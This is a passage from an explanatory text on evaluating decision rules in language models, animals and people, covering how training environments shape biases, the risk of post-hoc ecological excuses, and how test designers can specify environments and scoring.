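### What shaped the model

If a language model gives the wrong answer in a well-described test, someone may still defend the rule behind the answer by pointing to the environment that formed the rule. That environment could be the text the model learned to predict, the tasks it practised in later training, or the conditions in which people use it.

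The text that language models are trained on clearly affects how they perform. Thomas McCoy and colleagues named these effects "embers of autoregression", where autoregression means predicting each piece of text from what came before. Ku and colleagues recount that GPT-4 decoded messages in a simple cipher with 51% accuracy when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely sequence of words. The cipher worked the same way in both cases, so the likelihood of the answer should not have mattered.

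Bayes' rule suggests why it did. Suppose that a model's imperfect decoding favours the correct sentence over another by 10 to 1, but the other sentence is 1,000 times as common in ordinary text. A model that combines the two will favour the wrong sentence by 100 to 1. Relying on common phrases works well for reading a smudged letter, but it is a mistake when the cipher determines the answer exactly.

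Unlike natural selection, training on text doesn't penalize habits that lead to bad choices. A model that accurately predicts a gambler's bad reasoning scores well, and the gambler's losses don't affect its score.

Training on text can even reward probability matching. Developers usually score a model's predictions by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. Suppose that people playing the light game write "green" 70% of the time and "red" 30% of the time, in no predictable order. A model that gives "green" probability *q* has an average score of

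0.7 log *q* + 0.3 log(1 − *q*),

which is highest when *q* is 0.7. Apart from the numbers and a constant, this is the formula for the animals that nested in the valley or on the plateau. A model should therefore match people's guesses when it is predicting them, even though people would win more by always guessing green.

A model won't necessarily match probabilities when it plays the game itself. The models in Yang and Zhang's study chose the likelier answer almost every time, even when the researchers asked them to mix. Models don't simply copy human errors either. Ku and colleagues report that models chose among gambles almost perfectly rationally when they reasoned step by step. When asked to predict people's choices, the models greatly overestimated how rational people are.

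Later training is somewhat more like natural selection. In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from people's ratings, from another model or from a program that checks the answer. Training therefore rewards success only as the grader measures it. Vitali and Banaji note that training on human ratings teaches a model what people find acceptable, which may differ from what is accurate. Training on problems with a checkable answer avoids this, but the answer to a mathematics problem doesn't change over time, and solving it earns the same score however many others solve it. A model trained mostly on such problems would get little practice with change or competition.

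Public use shapes a model only if developers train on records of that use or rely on them when choosing which version to keep. Otherwise, public use is the target environment, and the model's success there cannot explain how it came to decide as it does.

A habit that led to high scores on realistic tasks is therefore more likely to be useful than one that only helps predict text, at least where the target environment resembles those tasks.

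### Stating the environment in advance

One way to avoid convenient stories about where a habit worked is to specify the environment before looking at the behaviour. Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, did this for people. Their method, *ecologically rational analysis*, has four main steps:

1. A language model invents realistic problems, such as predicting a person's weight from the calories they eat, and supplies example data.
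2. The researchers compare the statistics of these problems with those of real datasets.
3. They train a neural network on thousands of the problems, so that it learns to solve new ones from a few examples.
4. They give the network the same experiments as people and compare the results.

About 75% of the invented relationships between two quantities were straight lines, and most of these sloped upwards. A network trained on them learned rising lines more easily than falling ones, as people do, with average errors of 0.53 and 0.93 respectively. Its guesses about new data were also closer to people's than those of a network trained on problems researchers designed by hand. Across 15 experiments on learning and decision making, the method captured people's behaviour better than several established models.

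The results support the idea that people's expectations suit the problems they usually meet. They are weaker evidence about which experiences produced those expectations, since different environments can lead to similar behaviour. The comparison with real data is also essential, because a language model's information about the world comes largely from what people have written. The problems it generates could therefore reflect misconceptions shared by the people under study.

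The same approach could improve an answer key. Researchers could collect many real cases and calculate how informative clues such as clothes or a best-seller label usually are, instead of deciding that these clues should never matter. Anyone who disagreed with the key could then challenge the cases.

Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, inferred the assumed environment from the models' answers. They gave more than 20 models 11 questions that 48 students had answered in an earlier study. Each question involved two independent causes, either of which could produce an effect. The task was to estimate the probability of one of the causes or the effect from information about the other two. The questions didn't state how common the causes were or how reliably they produced the effect, so there was no single correct answer.

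The researchers described each model's answers with a formula for the probability of the effect:

1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *m*₁)^C₁ (1 − *m*₂)^C₂.

Here C₁ and C₂ are 1 if a cause is present and 0 if it is absent. The strengths of the two causes are *m*₁ and *m*₂, and *b* is the chance that something unmentioned produces the effect. Fitting *m*₁, *m*₂ and *b* to a model's answers shows in what kind of world those answers would be sensible.

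This matters for a supposed human bias called weak *explaining away*. If the effect has occurred and one cause is known to be present, there is less reason to believe in the other. People usually lower their estimate by less than researchers expect. Consider two invented reasoners who both use the formula correctly and think that each cause is present half the time:

| Assumptions | Chance of cause 1 if cause 2 is absent | Chance of cause 1 if cause 2 is present | Difference |
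|---|---|---|---|
| Strong causes (*m* = 0.9), nothing unmentioned (*b* = 0) | 100% | 52% | 48 points |
| Weaker causes (*m* = 0.6), other causes possible (*b* = 0.3) | 71% | 55% | 15 points |

The second reasoner shows much less explaining away without making a mistake. People showed a difference of about 10 points, and their other answers also suggested that they allowed for unmentioned causes. Most of the language models relied more strictly on the causes in the question and showed a much larger difference.

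Some human answers can't be defended this way. People also tended to think that one cause was more likely when the other was present, even before they knew whether the effect had occurred. This was an error whatever else they assumed, because the questions said that the causes were independent. Most of the models did not make it.

Dettki and colleagues warn that the models' strictness may be a weakness where uncertainty is unavoidable. For example, a patient may have an illness that isn't listed in the prompt, so a model that considers only the listed causes could be too confident in its diagnosis.

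## How to tell a wrong normative model from a real error

Dettki and colleagues looked for an environment in which each model's answers would be sensible. But such an environment exists for almost any behaviour, however foolish, so finding one does little to defend the answers.

### An excuse for every rule

A player of the light game might guess red on every prime-numbered trial and green on the rest. There are 25 primes up to 100, so over 100 trials this player can expect 25 × 0.3 + 75 × 0.7 = 60 correct guesses, ten fewer than by always guessing green.

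A second world could be identical to the light game except that the first departure from the prime rule ends all payments for good. Someone who always guesses green breaks the rule on trial 2, so in this world they earn only 0.7 of a payment on average. If *h* is the chance of being in this world, always guessing green earns 70 − 69.3*h* on average, while the prime rule earns 60 in either world. The prime rule is therefore better for anyone who puts *h* above about 14%. Following it will never change that person's estimate of *h*, because the two worlds look the same until someone breaks the rule.

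Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved a general version of this. They studied AIXI, an idealized agent that gives a starting probability to every environment a computer program could generate. For any policy a computer can carry out, they found starting probabilities that make AIXI follow that policy unless the expected reward from doing so is close to zero. They also proved that every policy is *Pareto optimal* across all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes this proof in terms of "buddy environments", which reward one policy and punish the others.

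Averaging over all environments does not solve the problem, because somebody has to choose how to weight them. Leike and Hutter showed that changing the weights can give any computable policy a nearly perfect score on a well-known measure of general intelligence, and can give AIXI nearly the lowest score.

An evaluator who is free to choose the agent's goal can also excuse anything. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a set of goals plus a "planner" that turns goals into behaviour. The same behaviour always fits at least three descriptions:

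- The person wants to do exactly what they did, and plans well.
- The person wants the opposite, and always picks the worst option.
- The person wants nothing in particular, and would do the same whatever the goal.

Choosing the simplest description does not help, because these three descriptions are likely to be simpler than a realistic account of someone's aims and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs some assumptions that do not come from behaviour. They also considered treating biases as optimal in an "ancestral" set of environments, but thought this would be extremely difficult to work out in practice and objected that it treats people's goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

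### Just-so stories and the replies

Psychologists have argued about a less extreme form of the problem. In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), Bowers and Davis complained that researchers who explain behaviour as nearly optimal can adjust their assumptions until the explanation fits.

One of their examples is an illusion in which objects seem to move more slowly at low contrast. Yair Weiss and colleagues explained it by assuming that most objects move slowly, so that people rely more on this expectation when they can't see well. They acknowledged that they had no direct evidence for the assumption. Other researchers then found that fast objects can seem even faster at low contrast. Defenders of the explanation answered that it could fit this result too, with a different assumption about how common high speeds are.

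Researchers can adjust the goals they assume just as freely. Football goalkeepers save the most penalties when they wait to see where the ball is going, but they usually jump early. One research team suggested that goalkeepers also care about appearing to try. Bowers and Davis find this plausible, but point out that if goalkeepers had waited, researchers would have called that optimal too. They want researchers to settle such assumptions "without regard to the data themselves".

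Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, replied that this confuses a framework with the models built within it. No single result could refute a framework such as evolution by natural selection. Scientists judge it by whether it keeps producing successful new predictions or keeps needing repairs. A model within the framework makes specific assumptions and can be wrong. Griffiths and colleagues added that "optimal" has no meaning until someone specifies the problem, so every optimal model must include assumptions about the environment.

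Researchers can also measure those assumptions. In an earlier study, Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked students to predict things like how long a man of a given age would live. They calculated the best predictions from real lifespan data, and the students' answers were often close.

But Bowers and Davis note that another team fitted the same answers equally well with a model in which each prediction used only two memories. Their rejoinder, *Is That What Bayesians Believe?* (2012), adds that a different set of assumptions about the environment will often fit just as well. It mentions a study that explained probability matching as a nearly optimal search for patterns. That study had not considered whether a simple, non-optimal learning network would also match. *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* raises the related problem that researchers choose which tasks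 to study and which model to apply to each.

Bowers and Davis are right that a good fit is weak evidence when the researcher chose the environment to produce it. But this is a reason to test each explanation rather than reject them all. Fawcett and colleagues propose finding the smallest amount of real-world complexity that would produce a bias, then predicting where the bias should be strong or weak. For example, many biases should be weaker in grazing animals, whose food is stable and widespread, than in animals that depend on fruit or nectar. If grazers were just as biased, that would count against the explanation, unless researchers had published only the positive results.

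### What would count against an excuse

Someone who defends a rule by appealing to an environment should have evidence of that environment apart from the rule itself. Jagadish and colleagues' method is one way to get it. In an earlier study, *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models* (2024), the same approach explained people's choices in two classification experiments better than seven other models of human learning. The method could have failed to match people, because the practice problems came from a separate source.

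The formative environment of a language model is unusually open to inspection, at least for its developer. According to *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), the problem a language model has to solve is defined by its training task, the distribution of its training data and its architecture. Suppose a developer says that a model overweights recent results because the rules of its training tasks kept changing. The developer can count the tasks whose rules changed, and if nearly all had fixed rules, the justification fails. Checking a claim about the target environment requires records of the jobs people will give the model.

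Another test is to change the environment and see whether the behaviour changes with it. In the earlier task where two options swap places with probability 0.1, copying the last winner is right 90% of the time. If the experimenter raises that probability to 0.9, copying the last winner is right only 10% of the time, and the best choice is the option that just lost. An agent that tracks how its environment changes should soon start choosing the last loser, so one that keeps copying the winner is not tracking the change.

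Some animals do adjust in this way. Fawcett and colleagues mention noisy miners, birds that search for nectar by remembering where the flowers are but use rules based on movement when hunting insects and other mobile prey. A description of the task can be enough to change people's choices, as Green and colleagues' cues did.

A rule that evolved long ago may be too rigid to change during an experiment, so failing this test does not prove that the rule was never useful. A researcher would then have to compare species or breed animals under different conditions. With language models, a developer could train one copy of a small model on steady tasks and another on changing tasks, then give both the same test.

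A good experiment also tests the ecological explanation against other explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues considered whether the starlings that gave up food for useless information might have been attracted to the light announcing food because it was a rare and pleasant surprise. They removed that light and kept the one announcing no food, so the birds could still infer from its absence that food was coming. If surprise had been the cause, the birds should have preferred the option with more food. They did at first, but switched within a few sessions and ended up choosing the informative option about 98% of the time.

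Other patterns would be hard to defend in any environment. If the experimenter assigns the options' names and listing order at random, and says so, neither gives the agent any information about which option is better. A belief that conditions change can't justify order effects like those in Foster's game. Suppose an agent copies the last winner on 90% of trials when that option is listed first and on 50% when it is listed second. Its average of 70% looks like a moderate preference for recent winners. A belief that conditions change might explain why the average is above 50%, but not the 40-point gap between the two orders.

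### Weighing gains against losses

An environment that favours a rule may exist but be too rare to justify using the rule. The next table gives long-run scores for the prime rule, two other fixed rules and an agent that works out which task it faces. The prime rule's figures are for 100 trials.

| Decision rule | Independent 70/30 light | Switching task |
|---|---|---|
| Guess red on prime-numbered trials | 60% | 50% |
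| Choose the option with the most wins so far | 70% | 50% |
| Choose the last winner | 58% | 90% |
| Work out which task it is, then use the better rule | 70% | 90% |

Compared with choosing the option with the most wins so far, picking the last winner loses 12 points per 100 trials in the light game and gains about 40 in the switching task. If *s* is the share of tasks that are of the switching kind, picking the last winner is the better fixed rule when

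40*s* > 12(1 − *s*),

which means that *s* must be above 12/52, or about 23%. In sessions of only 100 trials, the running total has less time to go wrong and scores about 60% in the switching task. The threshold then rises to about 27%.

Whether the rule is worth using also depends on how quickly the options swap. If they swap with probability 0.3, the last winner is right 70% of the time, and the rule is worth using only if at least about 38% of tasks are of this kind. If they swap with probability 0.45, that minimum share rises to 71%. Someone who defends the rule by saying that the world changes therefore has to say how quickly the options swap and how common such tasks are. The prime rule has no such threshold because it is never better than the running total in either task.

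An agent that identifies the task does better than any fixed rule. When 23% of tasks are of the switching kind, the two best fixed rules each average about 65%, while this agent averages about 75%.

It could identify the task from the order of the colours. If the two options in the switching task are also called green and red, a green is followed by another green 90% of the time there, but only 70% of the time in the light game. Each green that follows a green therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the switching task by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. A red after a red multiplies them by 0.9/0.3, or 3. A change from green to red multiplies them by a third, and a change from red to green by a seventh.

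Suppose an agent in the light game sees 20 typical transitions: ten from green to green, two from red to red, and four changes in each direction. This evidence favours the light game by about 1,750 to 1. In the switching task, nine repeats of each colour and one change in each direction would favour that task by about 9,000 to 1. Losing a few points during the first 20 trials matters little in a long session.

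Learning is much slower when the agent has to consider every possible rate of change. Yu and Cohen describe a simple method for this. In their model, α is the probability that the odds stay the same from one trial to the next. After each trial, the learner adjusts its estimate of α:

new estimate = old estimate + ε(*x* − *P*) × d*P*/dα.

Here *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, *P* is the probability the learner predicted, and ε is a small step size. The derivative d*P*/dα is how much a slightly higher α would have changed the prediction. If a higher α would have given a better prediction, the estimate goes up. In simulations with true values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the estimates ended up at or near the true values within 5,000 trials.

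This version needed about 50,000 trials for a completely random sequence. Yu and Cohen explain that when a learner believes the odds change almost every trial, each outcome contains very little information about the exact rate of change. The learner would struggle to distinguish odds that change every 1.15 trials from odds that change every 1.16. An agent in the light game may therefore keep reacting to chance runs for a whole session, unless it starts with a short list of possibilities or someone tells it the answer.

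The benefit of learning can also be too small to justify the effort. *Trust your gut* (Higginson, Fawcett and colleagues, 2018) modelled animals whose food supply switched between good and bad periods. Some used Bayes' rule to estimate current conditions from every search for food. Others relied only on their energy reserves, which tend to be low when food has been scarce. Over the equivalent of about 100 days of winter, the two groups' survival chances differed by less than 1% in most conditions tested. Bayesian learning had a strong advantage only when the food supply fluctuated severely and fairly often.

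Nobody can yet measure how much such learning burdens an animal, so Higginson and colleagues had to assume a figure to predict which method would evolve. The burden is easier to measure for software, which uses a known amount of time and computing power. Before criticizing a simple rule for doing worse than an ideal learner, an evaluator should lower the learner's score to account for the time and computing power it uses.

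### What an evaluator should write down

Many of these disputes would not arise if the test said more. An evaluator who is writing one should do four things:

- *State whether the probabilities can change.* "Green has a 70% chance on every trial, whatever came before" is enough for the light game. A changing task could say that the better option may switch without warning, about once every ten trials.
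- *Specify the other players.* The agent needs to know how many there are, how they choose, whether they can learn and how they share the reward. Suppose ten foragers split the food at sites with 70 and 30 units. "The other nine each visit the rich site with probability 0.7" makes the rich site the better choice. "You have competitors" does not settle the answer.
- *Score the behaviour against several environments.* The evaluator should choose them before seeing any results, on evidence about where people will use the agent. The report should give each score separately as well as any average, so that readers can apply their own weights.
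- *Report how much payoff the agent lost, as well as how often it departed from the answer key.*

Tests of whether an agent can detect a change or learn about a rival have to withhold some information from the agent. The evaluator should still specify the environment in the published scoring rule, and should compare the agent's choices with the best it could have done with the information it had, not with the choices of someone who knew in advance when the change would come.

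Departures and losses can give opposite impressions. The next table shows what happens to someone who matches probabilities in three versions of the light game, where the answer key is always green:

| Chance of green | Departures from the key per 100 trials | Payments lost per 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 49 | 1 |
| 70% | 30 | 12 |
| 90% | 10 | 8 |

An evaluator who only counted departures would think this player did worst in the 51% version, where matching loses almost nothing. The 90% version has about a fifth as many departures, but the loss is eight times as large.

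### When an instruction removes the excuse

If the experimenter truthfully tells a player that the draws are independent and green has a 70% chance every time, the player can no longer defend copying the last colour by saying that the colours might have come in streaks. This holds only if the player understood the instruction and had reason to believe it.

But a little distrust of the experimenter does not justify ignoring the instruction. Copying the last colour loses 12 points under the independent light and gains 16 under the streaky light described at the start. Copying makes sense only if the player thinks there is more than a 12/28 chance, or about 43%, that the instruction is false and the light is streaky. Even a player that suspicious should stop believing the light is streaky after watching enough independent lights.

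An evaluator can check whether a player understood the instruction by asking a question whose answer depends on it, such as how likely green is after five greens in a row. A player who says 50% or 90% has not understood, and the evaluator should explain the instruction again before scoring. As with Stanovich and West's participants, changing the answer after a clear explanation suggests that the first answer was a mistake or a misreading. If the player says 70% and still copies the last colour, a belief about the environment can't explain the copying.

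The reason may then be a habit that instructions do not reach, as with the sequential effects in reaction times.

An instruction removes doubt only about what it covers. "Green comes up 70% of the time" doesn't specify whether the draws are independent or whether other players will share the payment. The evaluator also has to state the goal, such as maximizing average winnings or avoiding a large loss, because even a full description of the environment doesn't specify it.

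Instructions matter more for language model agents than for starlings, because people usually tell these agents about their situation in words. Suppose a user says that a tool fails at random and that the agent should not abandon it after one failure. If the agent understands this and abandons the tool anyway, a training environment full of broken tools might explain the habit, but the habit would still be unsuitable for a job in which users give true information and expect the agent to act on it.
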